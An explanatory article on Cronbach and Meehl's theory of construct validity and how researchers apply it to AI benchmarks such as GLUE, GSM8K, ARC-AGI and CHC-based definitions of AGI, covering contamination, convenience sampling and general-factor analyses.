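# Cronbach and Meehl's construct validity and its use in judging AI benchmarks

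## What Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955

In psychology, a construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety, intelligence or reasoning ability. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of a construct. The American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the classic account in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They wrote about tests of human personality and ability, and researchers now also assess the construct validity of the benchmarks that developers use to compare AI models.

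A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers share to compare models. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) includes in its definition that users take the tasks to represent some problem or set of abilities. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) keeps that element in an updated definition and adds tests in which people interact with the model. GLUE, a well-known collection of English-language tasks, is short for General Language Understanding Evaluation. A model's score on GLUE records how it did on GLUE's items, but what would show that a benchmark's score measures the ability it is named after?

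### Four kinds of validation

In 1950 the American Psychological Association appointed a committee, chaired by Cronbach, to specify what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Testing had spread quickly through American schools, hospitals and businesses, and many of the people giving the tests had little training. Kindel (2022) writes in *Much Ado about Test Standards in Postwar US Psychology* that the committee's 1954 report became the basis for the modern notion of construct validity.

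An early draft of the committee's report criticised the Study of Values, a questionnaire by the personality psychologist Gordon Allport, because people could score as holding "theoretical" values by endorsing clear thinking, whether or not they thought clearly. Allport objected, and the committee dropped the passage. The general idea of construct validity took shape in a subcommittee, where Meehl and a colleague, R. C. Challman, were considering projective techniques such as the Rorschach inkblot test, in which a tester infers personality from what someone sees in an ambiguous image.

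The committee distinguished four kinds of validation. In predictive validation, the tester gives the test, waits, and correlates the scores with a criterion, an outcome that everyone accepts as the standard. Concurrent validation works the same way, except that the tester collects the criterion at about the same time as the test scores, often because the test might replace something slower (for example, a multiple-choice spelling test might replace dictation). In content validation, the tester defines a universe of possible items and samples from it systematically.

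All of these procedures take a criterion or a universe of content as given. An employer who hires with a block-moving test, for example, cares only whether the score predicts job performance, not what underlies skill with blocks. Construct validation is for cases where investigators accept no criterion or universe of content as an adequate definition of the quality they want to measure.

Cronbach and Meehl give an example of how a criterion can fail. A psychologist wants to know whether counting the dots on a figure in the Bender-Gestalt drawing test indicates "compulsive rigidity", and uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. One patient does not count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid, explaining that he was rather easy-going but leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Dot-counting may be just as good a sample of rigidity as blotter-straightening, so it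 is arbitrary to judge the test by the rating. Checking the psychiatrist against a better criterion does not help, because that criterion would need checking too. "Language understanding" has the same problem, since there is no agreed list of everything it covers and no single outcome that establishes who has it.

### The anxiety example

In the paper's main illustration, which uses invented numbers, scores on a test X correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when an experimenter tells them that they have failed a Psychology I exam. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. For someone who only wants to predict sweating, the coefficient and a description of the sample and conditions are the complete result, which needs no interpretation.

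Interpretation begins when someone offers the .50 as evidence that test X measures proneness to anxiety. Perhaps it measures academic aspiration, since ambitious students also have reason to sweat over a failed exam. On that reading the results should look different if the experimenter threatens the students' finances instead of their grades. So the investigator collects more facts about X:

| Compared with test X | Correlation |
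|---|---|
| Palm sweating at news of a failed exam | .50 |
| Fraternity brothers' ratings of "tenseness" | .45 |
| Loss of intellectual efficiency under painful electric shock | .55 |
| Taylor Anxiety scale, an existing questionnaire | .68 |
| Social class, vocational aim, value-orientation | negligible |

Average scores on X also follow a sensible order across four diagnostic groups: anxiety state, reactive depression, "normal" and psychopathic personality. Sweating at the threat of failing psychology correlates .60 with sweating at the threat of failing mathematics, so the reaction is not specific to one course.

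The bottom row of the table is evidence against the rival reading, that Test X measures academic aspiration. A measure of aspiration should correlate with students' career goals and values. Test X correlates with neither, so it is fairly safe to drop the aspiration hypothesis. Psychologists now call the agreement in the upper rows convergent evidence and the lack of correlation in the bottom row discriminant evidence.

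Cronbach and Meehl say the results justify substantial confidence in X only if the current theory of anxiety can accommodate all the positive correlations and does not predict correlations where the investigator found none. Without a theory of anxiety, the investigator could not tell which results support X and which count against it.

### The nomological network

Cronbach and Meehl called such a theory a nomological network, meaning the set of laws, strict or statistical, that link a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. They set it out in six principles. The first is that saying scientifically what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. "Anxiety", for example, gets its meaning from statements such as "anxious people sweat more under threat". These laws can connect two observable things, a construct and something observable, or two constructs. Under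 the third principle, a construct is admissible only if at least some of the laws around it involve observations, although the chain of reasoning from the construct to an observation may be long.

The remaining principles cover how a network develops and when two procedures measure the same construct. Learning more about a construct means adding laws to its network or making the existing ones more definite, and a new construct will have few laws. An addition must either yield predictions that observation confirms or reduce the number of laws needed to account for the same observations. When an observation doesn't fit the network, scientists have some freedom in choosing which part to change. Two very different procedures can measure the same thing if the network ties both to the same construct. Physicists use quite different methods to measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a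 room, but they call both "temperature" because the theory of heat justifies treating them as the same quantity.

Cronbach and Meehl also use temperature to show how a measure can become more trusted than the criterion it was first checked against. The concept began with the observation that some things feel hotter than others. A column of mercury does not look much like an index of hotness, but its expansion turned out to match felt temperature, and observers agreed closely in their readings. The readings also made other regularities tidier, since samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Kinetic theory then explained why mercury expands with heat. By that point, nobody would have corrected a thermometer by touch, although touch had been the original standard.

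Alfred Binet's early intelligence tests followed a similar path. Psychologists first valued Binet's scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments, and would have discarded it otherwise. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, a psychologist who found no error in the testing would trust the score and ask what was interfering with the child's schoolwork or the teachers' judgment. Cronbach and Meehl call this lifting ourselves by our bootstraps and consider it legitimate. It is, but only because other kinds of evidence had accumulated in the meantime, since disagreement with the teachers would not by itself show that the test was the better measure.

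Cronbach and Meehl allow a claim of construct validation only if the network is connected to observations through explicit, public steps of inference. Otherwise, a loose enough theory could excuse any result. "Rationalization is not construct validation", they write, and a test's proponent cannot keep dismissing recurrent negative results. They also require that the people who use a construct accept substantially the same network. If one researcher takes aggressiveness to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it does not.

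Cronbach and Meehl acknowledged that psychology fell far short of this picture. Its laws were crude and only partly explicit, so its constructs were vague. On their account, we will know precisely what anxiety is only when we know all the laws that involve it. It is unclear how much a sketchy network of laws can rule out, and later critics, including the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, have objected to networks as a foundation for validity.

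### What counts as evidence

The paper leaves the kind of study open. A result supports an interpretation of a test if the theory behind that interpretation predicted it, so the same result can count for one interpretation and against another.

Comparing groups is the simplest case. Thurstone and Chave checked a scale of attitudes toward the church by comparing church members with people who did not attend. The scale was meant to measure attitude rather than attendance, but similar scores in the two groups would have cast serious doubt on it. A perfect separation would also have been a bad sign, because some churchgoers are lukewarm and some people who don't attend are devout. For a similar reason, Cronbach and Meehl would suspect an intelligence-test item that correlated .95 with age among schoolchildren, even though test-makers initially choose items that older children do better on.

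If two tests are supposed to measure the same construct, their scores should correlate. If they do not, the fault may lie in either test or in the construct, and the investigator cannot determine which from the correlation alone. Factor analysis, a statistical method for explaining many correlations with a few dimensions, can help investigators see where a construct might be split into parts.

Internal structure is how a test's items relate to one another. If dominance is a general tendency, items about dominant behaviour should correlate. But high consistency among items supports a test only when the theory calls for it, and it can even lower validity. One analysis of the Interpretation of Data test found that scores reflected reasoning skill but also, strongly, a habit of choosing "probably true" over "certainly true" whatever the item was about. Such a habit can raise a test's consistency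 while making it a worse measure of reasoning.

Investigators can also retest people after an interval to see how their scores change, but they learn more by intervening deliberately. If scores on a personality test differ greatly when the instructions change from "tell the truth" to "make yourself look good to an employer", any one score can describe the person's typical behaviour only to a limited extent. For coaching, the paper uses a distinction from the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen. If coaching raises a pupil's test score and also improves the pupil's intellectual work at school, the rise is consistent with the test being a valid measure of intellectual functioning. If coaching raises the score without improving schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of that construct.

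Finally, one can observe how people arrive at their answers. If pupils lose marks on a mathematics test because they misread the questions, a low score may not mean that they are weak at mathematics. A study using this method found that the Navy's Relative Movement Test drew on two abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. One can also examine the scoring rule. Many researchers had defined empathy as skill in predicting how a briefly observed stranger would fill in a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on several attributes of the judge that affect how he or she sees anyone, so they could not be evidence of an ability to understand particular people.

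### Putting bounds on validity

Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to do more than reject the hypothesis that a test has no validity. They wanted the degree of validity stated as definitely as possible, ideally as the share of the variance in scores (the differences between people) that the construct accounts for. An exact figure is rarely available, but researchers can sometimes put bounds on it, as the paper shows with a supposed test of creativity.

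Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variance that two measures share. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% (.40 × .40) of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity, and at most 84% can be relevant. Suppose the test also correlates .60 with performance on a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity. If creativity is all that the two measures have in common, this correlation equals the test's correlation with creativity multiplied by the laboratory problem's correlation with creativity. The laboratory problem's correlation with creativity cannot exceed 1, so the test's must be at least .60, which puts creativity's share of the variance at 36% (.60 × .60) or more. That share therefore seems to lie between 36% and 84%.

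The interval is wide, and both ends rest on assumptions. The lower bound fails if the test and the laboratory problem share something besides creativity, such as patience with puzzles, and Cronbach and Meehl call it tentative for that reason. The upper bound depends on how creativity is defined, because someone who thinks knowledge is part of creativity has no reason to exclude the 16%. More studies would narrow the range.

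### When a prediction fails

If a result contradicts the prediction, the test may not measure the construct, the theory that generated the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may not have tested the prediction properly.

If the investigator can point to a specific fault of procedure, the remedy is to run an adequate study. Deciding whether to revise the test or the theory is harder. For example, a psychologist's theory might predict certain signs in the Rorschach responses of paranoid patients, but the signs turn out to be no more common among them than among others. The result shows that the link between the signs and paranoia is undependable, but not whether to revise the test or the theory. A theory with extensive and varied support can outweigh a new test, while a test with a long record of successful predictions can force a change in the theory. Most cases in the psychology of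 1955 fell between these two, and the paper describes the choice as a gamble about where to direct effort.

Cronbach and Meehl use an imaginary intelligence test to show how evidence can undermine a theory. The investigator starts with seven subtests. Vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities correlate with one another, while reaction time, line bisection and a test of touch share almost nothing with any common factor. The investigator concludes that intelligence is the manipulation of words. Low scorers also misread complex directions and fall for fallacious arguments, which supports this interpretation. But a block-design test with instructions in pantomime then proves to depend heavily on the same factor, which casts doubt on the verbal interpretation.

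Such a revision is acceptable only if whoever changes the test, its scoring or the theory gathers new data to check the change, normally before publishing it. An investigator who changed the theory to fit one set of results learns nothing from the fact that it fits them.

A test's developer may privately trust the test over the theory and keep working, but for people who want to use it, the burden of proof is on the test. Until predictions and data fit well, users can treat its scores at best as suggestions to check against other evidence.

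Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences", so "is this test valid?" is, strictly, also the wrong question. People can draw several inferences from one test, some sound and others not. For example, Strong's Vocational Interest Blank compared young people's interests with those of men who were content in various occupations. Most students with high engineering scores were in engineering careers 19 years later. This supports using the engineering score to forecast careers, but it only weakly supports the artist score, because interest in art may settle later in life. If thirty of the scores had passed the same check, it would be unreasonable to have no confidence in the thirty-first.

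### How psychology has followed the advice

The term "construct validity" was adopted much more widely than the practice. Schimmack (2021) argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow the recommendation to quantify construct validity with nomological networks, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

Surveys of published work support at least the second half of this. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measurement Matters* describes a review of 35 articles published in a leading social psychology journal in 2014. The articles used 433 scales, about half without citing a validation study and one in five without any information about the scale's measurement properties. Goos, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement reliability, construct validity, and transparent reporting*, examined influential studies and large multi-laboratory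 replications of them. Reports of the original studies gave validity evidence for 8 of 38 multiple-item measures (21.1%), and the replication protocols did so for 5 of 35 (14.3%).

Missing evidence does not prove that a measure is bad, since someone may have validated it elsewhere. But the evidence is not reassuring when researchers do collect it. *Hidden Invalidity Among 15 Commonly Used Measures in Social and Personality Psychology* reports on 26 scales with data from 144,496 experimental sessions. When the researchers checked only internal consistency, as is usual, 88% of the scales looked good. Only one scale (4%) still looked good after they added stability over time, factor structure and whether the scale works alike across age and gender groups. Even this fuller set of checks covers only the structure of the scores and leaves out most of what a nomological network would predict about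 the world outside the questionnaire.

Schimmack's remedy is to measure each construct by at least three independent methods and fit a statistical model that separates the construct from the effects of each method. The limited evidence from such studies suggests that 30% to 50% of the variance in rating scales is valid. In one data set, mothers, fathers and teachers rated whether children listened and whether they were organised, two supposedly distinct symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Once the model allowed for differences between raters, the two symptoms correlated .99, so the ratings provided no evidence that they were distinct.

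This programme is more numerical than the one Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955. They doubted that a single coefficient could usually express construct validity and held that weighing diverse evidence could never be entirely quantitative. Others want to abandon the network. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* proposes that researchers evaluate scientific theories by how well they explain, and treat the validation of tests as a separate job. The measurement theorist Michael Kane objects that most areas of research lack the theory that a full validation needs. Schimmack grants that this may be true of educational testing but not of basic psychology, and notes that by 1987 industrial psychologists had estimated the validity of their measures with only rudimentary theories, finding that less than half of the variance reflected the construct.

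## Stating what a benchmark is supposed to measure

Anyone judging a benchmark has to start by naming the construct its scores are supposed to reflect, then ask whether the tasks and scoring rule represent it. Jacobs and Wallach (2021) urged computer scientists to work this way in *Measurement and Fairness*. They studied software that treats some groups of people unfairly and traced much of the harm to poor proxies for constructs.

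### Health-care costs as a stand-in for need

Many US health-care providers use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra support to people with complex health problems. They want to enrol the patients who need care most. Need is a construct, so the developers of many of these systems used cost instead. Their software predicts each patient's future costs from past costs and treats the patients with the highest predicted costs as those who need care most.

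Cost here is an operationalization of need, meaning a concrete procedure that stands in for the construct. A measurement model is the set of statistical assumptions that link a construct to things people can observe. The key assumption here is that greater need produces greater cost. This assumption fails when two equally ill patients have unequal access to care, because the one with less access will have lower costs. Jacobs and Wallach cite Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues' analysis of one such system. Only 18% of the patients the system selected were Black, and Black and white patients with comparable future costs did not have comparable health.

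The usual check in machine learning would have missed this. Developers normally test a model on data that they held back from training, and a system that predicted future costs perfectly would pass that test while still ranking patients wrongly by need. Jacobs and Wallach therefore ask for evidence of construct validity, which they divide into seven aspects:

| Aspect | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
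| Face | Do the measurements look plausible? | Ranking people's social status by income puts a chief executive above a barista |
| Content | Does the operationalization cover all of the construct and nothing else? | Cost reflects access to care as well as illness |
| Convergent | Do the measurements agree with other, validated measures of the same construct? | A statistical model gave a low score to a teacher whose principal, colleagues and pupils' parents all praised her |
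| Discriminant | Do the measurements track other constructs more than they should? | Cost-based measurements of need correlated strongly with race |
| Predictive | Do the measurements predict related things that did not go into them? | Equal costs did not go with equal health |
| Hypothesis | Do the measurements support interesting hypotheses about the construct? | Measuring status by income should mostly reproduce the finding that people of lower status have worse health |
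| Consequential | What happens when people use the measurements? | Choosing patients by cost makes racial gaps in health worse |

Jacobs and Wallach require whoever measures a construct to say which meaning they have in mind, even if others define it differently. They illustrate this with COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics called it unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its developer replied that Black and white defendants rated high-risk were equally likely to reoffend. The two sides had different ideas of fairness, so a better formula could not have settled the argument. Benchmark developers can have the same kind of disagreement if they use "reasoning" to mean different things.

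Jacobs and Wallach draw on later authors such as Jane Loevinger and Samuel Messick for their account of validity, and do not cite Cronbach and Meehl. They take the consequential aspect of validity from Messick.

### ImageNet, GLUE and "general" ability

Raji and colleagues raised a similar problem with two benchmarks that researchers treated as measures of general ability. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that one of its creators later described as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE were supposed to measure general language understanding. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE and called this a milestone "toward general AI".

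Raji and colleagues argue that if these benchmarks tested a general ability, their creators would have chosen the tasks systematically or derived them from a theory of that ability. They call collections like ImageNet and GLUE "samples of convenience". ImageNet's creators took their labels from 12 branches of WordNet, an existing database of English words, and the categories range from particular dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. GLUE's creators informally asked colleagues for ideas and received 30 proposals. They dropped many for practical reasons, such as licensing problems or models already scoring too well. The eight or nine remaining tasks all involved classifying single sentences or pairs of sentences, and they left out pragmatics, the study of how context affects meaning.

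"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" also makes the stronger claim that no dataset could measure general ability. It compares benchmarks to a museum in a children's book, where the Muppet Grover visits rooms that supposedly contain everything in the whole wide world. The rooms are arbitrary, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. A dataset is also finite, and particular people made it at a particular time and place, so it cannot represent general ability.

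"General" here means general within one kind of ability, such as vision or language. Raji and colleagues set artificial general intelligence aside and treat claims about single abilities as the more immediate issue. They also use "construct validity" more loosely than Cronbach and Meehl, whom they do not cite, to mean how well a dataset and its scoring represent a task. They take this definition from a 1998 article by O'Leary-Kelly and Vokurka. Most of their evidence is about what Cronbach and Meehl called content validity. They look at what is in the benchmarks and how it got there, rather than deriving predictions from a theory of language understanding and checking GLUE scores against them.

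### Can a finite set of tasks measure a general ability?

Convenience sampling is an empirical fault that better design can reduce. ImageNet's creators could have collected more photographs from India, and GLUE's creators could have listed the skills that understanding English requires and written tasks for each. The claim that no dataset can be general is one of principle and would hold however carefully someone chose the tasks.

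A finite dataset does not by itself prevent a benchmark from measuring a broad ability. Every psychological test samples a wider domain. A vocabulary test might contain only 50 words, but if the tester drew them at random from a dictionary, the result gives a reasonable estimate of how many words in the dictionary a person knows. A measure does not even have to resemble its domain, since a thermometer is not a sample of hot things. On Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 account, a small and unusual set of tasks could be a good measure of language understanding if its scores related to other things as a theory of language understanding predicted.

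Raji and colleagues' best reply is that adding more tasks to a benchmark of general language understanding would not fix it. A random sample has to be drawn from a defined set, and nobody can list all the uses of language as one can list the words in a dictionary. Understanding language also takes knowledge of the world, which is open-ended. And if understanding depends on physical and social experience, as several researchers they cite believe, text-only tasks will leave that experience out however many a developer adds.

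*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) states the difficulty more precisely, using a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. This fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but it fits just as well the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue", a word that covers green things examined before some future date and blue things first examined after it. Similarly, a high score on a legal benchmark fits "general legal reasoning", but also "answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied" and "recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources". More questions of the same kind may not show which description is correct.

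This supports the point about adding rooms if the new rooms are like the old ones, but different rooms can help. Reynolds lists several ways to support a wider claim, including testing directly on the cases of interest, deliberately varying features that might matter, and repeating the test with new kinds of task. Similarly, investigators using generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics, estimate how well a score generalizes across a range of conditions they have declared in advance. The estimate doesn't apply to conditions outside that range.

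Raji and colleagues are right to criticize claims of ability with no stated limits, but their argument does not show that broad abilities are unmeasurable. A developer could define the construct as understanding everyday written English, for example, and collect evidence that the benchmark measures it. Raji and colleagues recommend keeping benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks and studying broader abilities by other methods, such as audits, error analysis and test suites that systematically cover different types of item. A test suite is also finite, but its designers choose items to find out where a system fails, and nobody has to treat the total score as a measure of general ability.

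### A review of 445 benchmarks

Two famous benchmarks might not be typical, so a broader review is useful. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for large language models. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, then narrowed the set with a keyword search, a screening by GPT-4o mini and a manual check. Next, 29 expert reviewers answered a fixed list of questions about each of the remaining papers. Bean and colleagues cite Cronbach and Meehl, although they call the construct a "phenomenon".

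| What the reviewers recorded | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The paper defines the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| The authors chose items only by convenience | 12.3% |
| The authors chose items partly by convenience | a further 27.0% |
| The paper gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| The paper uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

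The 53.4% is less encouraging than it looks, because an argument that the design captured what users want could count as authors assessing the validity of their own benchmark. The reviewers also asked whether authors had compared their results with those from a more realistic setting, for example by checking whether models that do well on medical exam questions are also better at supporting doctors. They recorded such a comparison for only 23 benchmarks and classed another 119 as already realistic.

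The figures are also shaky. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Agreement was much lower on several of the questions behind the table:

| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Does the paper define the phenomenon? | 0.073 |
| How did the authors sample the items? | 0.122 |
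| Do the authors assess the benchmark's validity? | 0.305 |
| Is the definition contested? | 0.317 |

The two reviewers agreed on whether a paper defined its phenomenon for 54% of papers. This was a yes-or-no question, so guessing would have produced about 50% agreement, and other reviewers could easily have produced a figure quite different from 78.2%. The disagreement may be a bad sign for the benchmarks, since a clear definition should be easy to spot, but the question may also have been ambiguous.

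Bean and colleagues acknowledge another limit. They covered only conference papers, so they missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

### GSM8K: school mathematics or reasoning?

Bean and colleagues apply their recommendations to GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school math word problems. The phenomenon it is meant to measure is multi-step mathematical reasoning. A model gives a short answer to each problem, which counts as correct only if it exactly matches the stored answer.

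Much of the design is sound. The creators used newly written problems instead of an old dataset, gave the writers varied starting prompts, and had people check the results. They also compared models over several runs and reported how much the scores varied.

To solve GSM8K's problems, a model has to understand the wording and do the arithmetic as well as reason. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator, but the benchmark does not include one, so scores may differ just because some testers provide a calculator and others don't. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with a mathematical expression, which the scoring program would evaluate. They also suggest labelling each problem by how much reading comprehension and reasoning it requires. GSM8K's creators did not analyse the models' errors. A wrong answer might come from a misread question, a slip in arithmetic or a bad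 plan, and only the bad plan clearly reflects poor reasoning.

Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but that inferring "logical reasoning" from that performance needs more explanation. Good content validity provides much of the support for the claim about mathematics, because the problems are close to being a sample of grade-school mathematics questions. The claim about reasoning needs evidence from outside GSM8K, such as whether models with higher scores also do better on logic problems that involve no arithmetic.

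### Contamination

Even the inference to school mathematics fails if a model has memorised the answers. Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies, end up in a model's training data. It can happen by accident because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text. For the same reason, researchers cannot simply give models an established human intelligence test. Freiesleben (2026) notes in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that the score might then measure memory for the answers. Contamination resembles the coaching Cronbach and Meehl discussed, which raises a pupil's test score without improving schoolwork.

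Models did significantly worse on a new set of questions similar to GSM8K's, and Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely reason. Such a drop is convincing evidence of contamination only if the new questions are no harder than the old ones, which researchers can check by giving both sets to people. A benchmark can also become less useful without contamination, because developers who keep whichever techniques raise the score on a popular benchmark gradually specialise their methods for it.

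Benchmark developers can keep some items secret, generate new ones by computer, or include a canary string, a unique piece of text that makes copies of the benchmark easy to find in training data. Secrecy works only if the companies being tested cannot access the items. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and neither disclosed the partnership until OpenAI released results for its o3 model. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), OpenAI and Epoch AI had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Outsiders therefore had little basis for ruling out that it had, although this does not show that it did.

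In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that many flawed benchmarks together can estimate an ability better than any one of them. This should work for independent errors, such as occasional mistakes in answer keys, but it works less well for contamination, which tends to raise scores wherever it occurs.

### What critics have made of the review

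Branford and Kraft use the review to argue that the lack of evidence for construct validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading, and guilty of overselling claims". I think this is stronger than the review supports. A benchmark without published evidence of validity may still be a good measure, and the benchmark in Bean and colleagues' own worked example did fairly well.

The charge of overselling fits the review's data particularly badly. The reviewers asked whether each paper's claims were consistent with its own definition of the phenomenon. They answered yes 435 times and no 18 times, and agreement on this question was high (0.854). Papers can still oversell through a grand name or a loose definition, but much of the exaggeration may come later, when companies and journalists report the scores, as in Microsoft's announcement about SuperGLUE.

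*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the 16.0% figure does not make all the reported differences between benchmark results noise. A large gap on thousands of items may be real even if nobody calculated a margin of error, but a one-point gap on 200 items could easily be luck. Readers often cannot check, because many developers publish only total scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing the result on every item, which would help others work out what drives a model's score.

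Other critics have concentrated on how to define the construct. Branford and Kraft adopt a procedure from Hanna Wallach and colleagues, in which developers start from the various things people mean by a term and settle on one explicit definition for a stated purpose before they write the test. A software engineer checking whether a model will make mistakes in an application may need a different definition of "mathematical ability" from a cognitive scientist comparing the model with people.

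Freiesleben would have researchers go beyond a definition and set out a nomological network before they write any items, starting from an established theory of human abilities. In that theory, reasoning includes continuing sequences, solving syllogisms and planning several steps ahead, and it should correlate with working memory. A reasoning benchmark made up only of mathematics problems would leave out much of this, a fault that psychologists call construct underrepresentation. Freiesleben accepts that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in language models than in people. Starting from the human theory is still useful, because people who read that a model can "reason" will take the word in its human sense.

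A vague definition also makes later checks hard to interpret. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, point out that if two reasoning benchmarks rank models differently, one or both may be invalid, or they may measure different things that people reasonably call reasoning. Researchers cannot tell which explanation is right by comparing both with a trusted benchmark, because few benchmarks, if any, have been through construct validation.

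## Testing whether benchmark scores measure general intelligence

When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither defined AGI or named a test for it.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which a model explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal for itself. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that success on ARC-AGI was impressive but, despite the benchmark's name, not proof of AGI.

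On Cronbach and Meehl's account, no single score could prove that a benchmark measures general intelligence. Researchers would need a theory of general intelligence and would have to test its predictions about scores.

### From a theory to predictions

Freiesleben adapts the 1955 approach to benchmarks in four steps, using reasoning as the example:

| Step | What researchers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
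| Define the network | Say which tasks make up the ability, how much each counts, and how the ability relates to others | Reasoning should go with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence |
| Build task benchmarks | Write a benchmark for each task, then check its content, its agreement with other benchmarks of that task and its ability to predict outcomes | Two separately written sets of number sequences should give models similar scores |
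| Check the correlations | Combine the task scores into ability scores for many models and compare the correlations with the network | Models that reason better should also have better working memory |
| Resolve conflicts | Revise the benchmarks or the network, then test again | If reasoning and working memory do not correlate, look for faults in both benchmarks |

Psychologists can seldom test the same people on enough constructs to fill in a detailed network. Running a model on another benchmark is much easier, so the method may suit AI better than it suited psychology. When results conflict with the network, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because machine-learning researchers have only begun to validate them carefully.

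Freiesleben's starting network is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed by factor-analysing a century of test results. The theory has three levels. Narrow abilities, such as induction, are at the bottom and group into broad abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and processing speed. A general factor, *g*, is at the top. It represents the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others, a pattern Charles Spearman reported in 1904. A single dimension typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test batteries.

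Applied to AI models, CHC makes at least two predictions. Models that do better on one kind of benchmark should tend to do better on the others. Benchmarks of the same broad ability should also correlate more strongly with one another than with benchmarks of different abilities. Kearns explains that the second prediction matters because, if scores on a mathematics benchmark correlate as strongly with scores on geography trivia as with scores on another mathematics benchmark, nothing shows that either mathematics benchmark measures mathematics in particular.

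Testing the first prediction requires convergent evidence, and testing the second requires both convergent and discriminant evidence. Freiesleben and Kearns both credit these ideas to Cronbach and Meehl, but the terms "convergent and discriminant validation" come from a 1959 article by Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske.

### Grading models against human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of cognitive abilities to define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It adapts tasks from human test batteries and groups them into ten domains worth 10 points each. A model that earns all 100 points counts as AGI.

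| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, so the 57 is no guide to newer ones.

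The total also depends on how one combines the domain scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an ordinary average lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because the model scored zero for storing new memories.

Neither kind of average shows that the ten domains relate to one another in models as they do in people. Checking that takes scores from many models, because the scores of only two models on any pair of domains will lie on a straight line whether or not the domains are related. Hendrycks and colleagues use "general" to mean competent across many domains, but in psychology, as Krakauer points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), general intelligence refers to the correlations between abilities. If some models in a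 group were slightly better than others at everything, the group could have a strong general factor even if none of the models were close to AGI.

### A general factor in benchmark scores

The first CHC prediction holds up well. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark was strongly related to it, with loadings above .76. They take this as a sign that many benchmarks are redundant.

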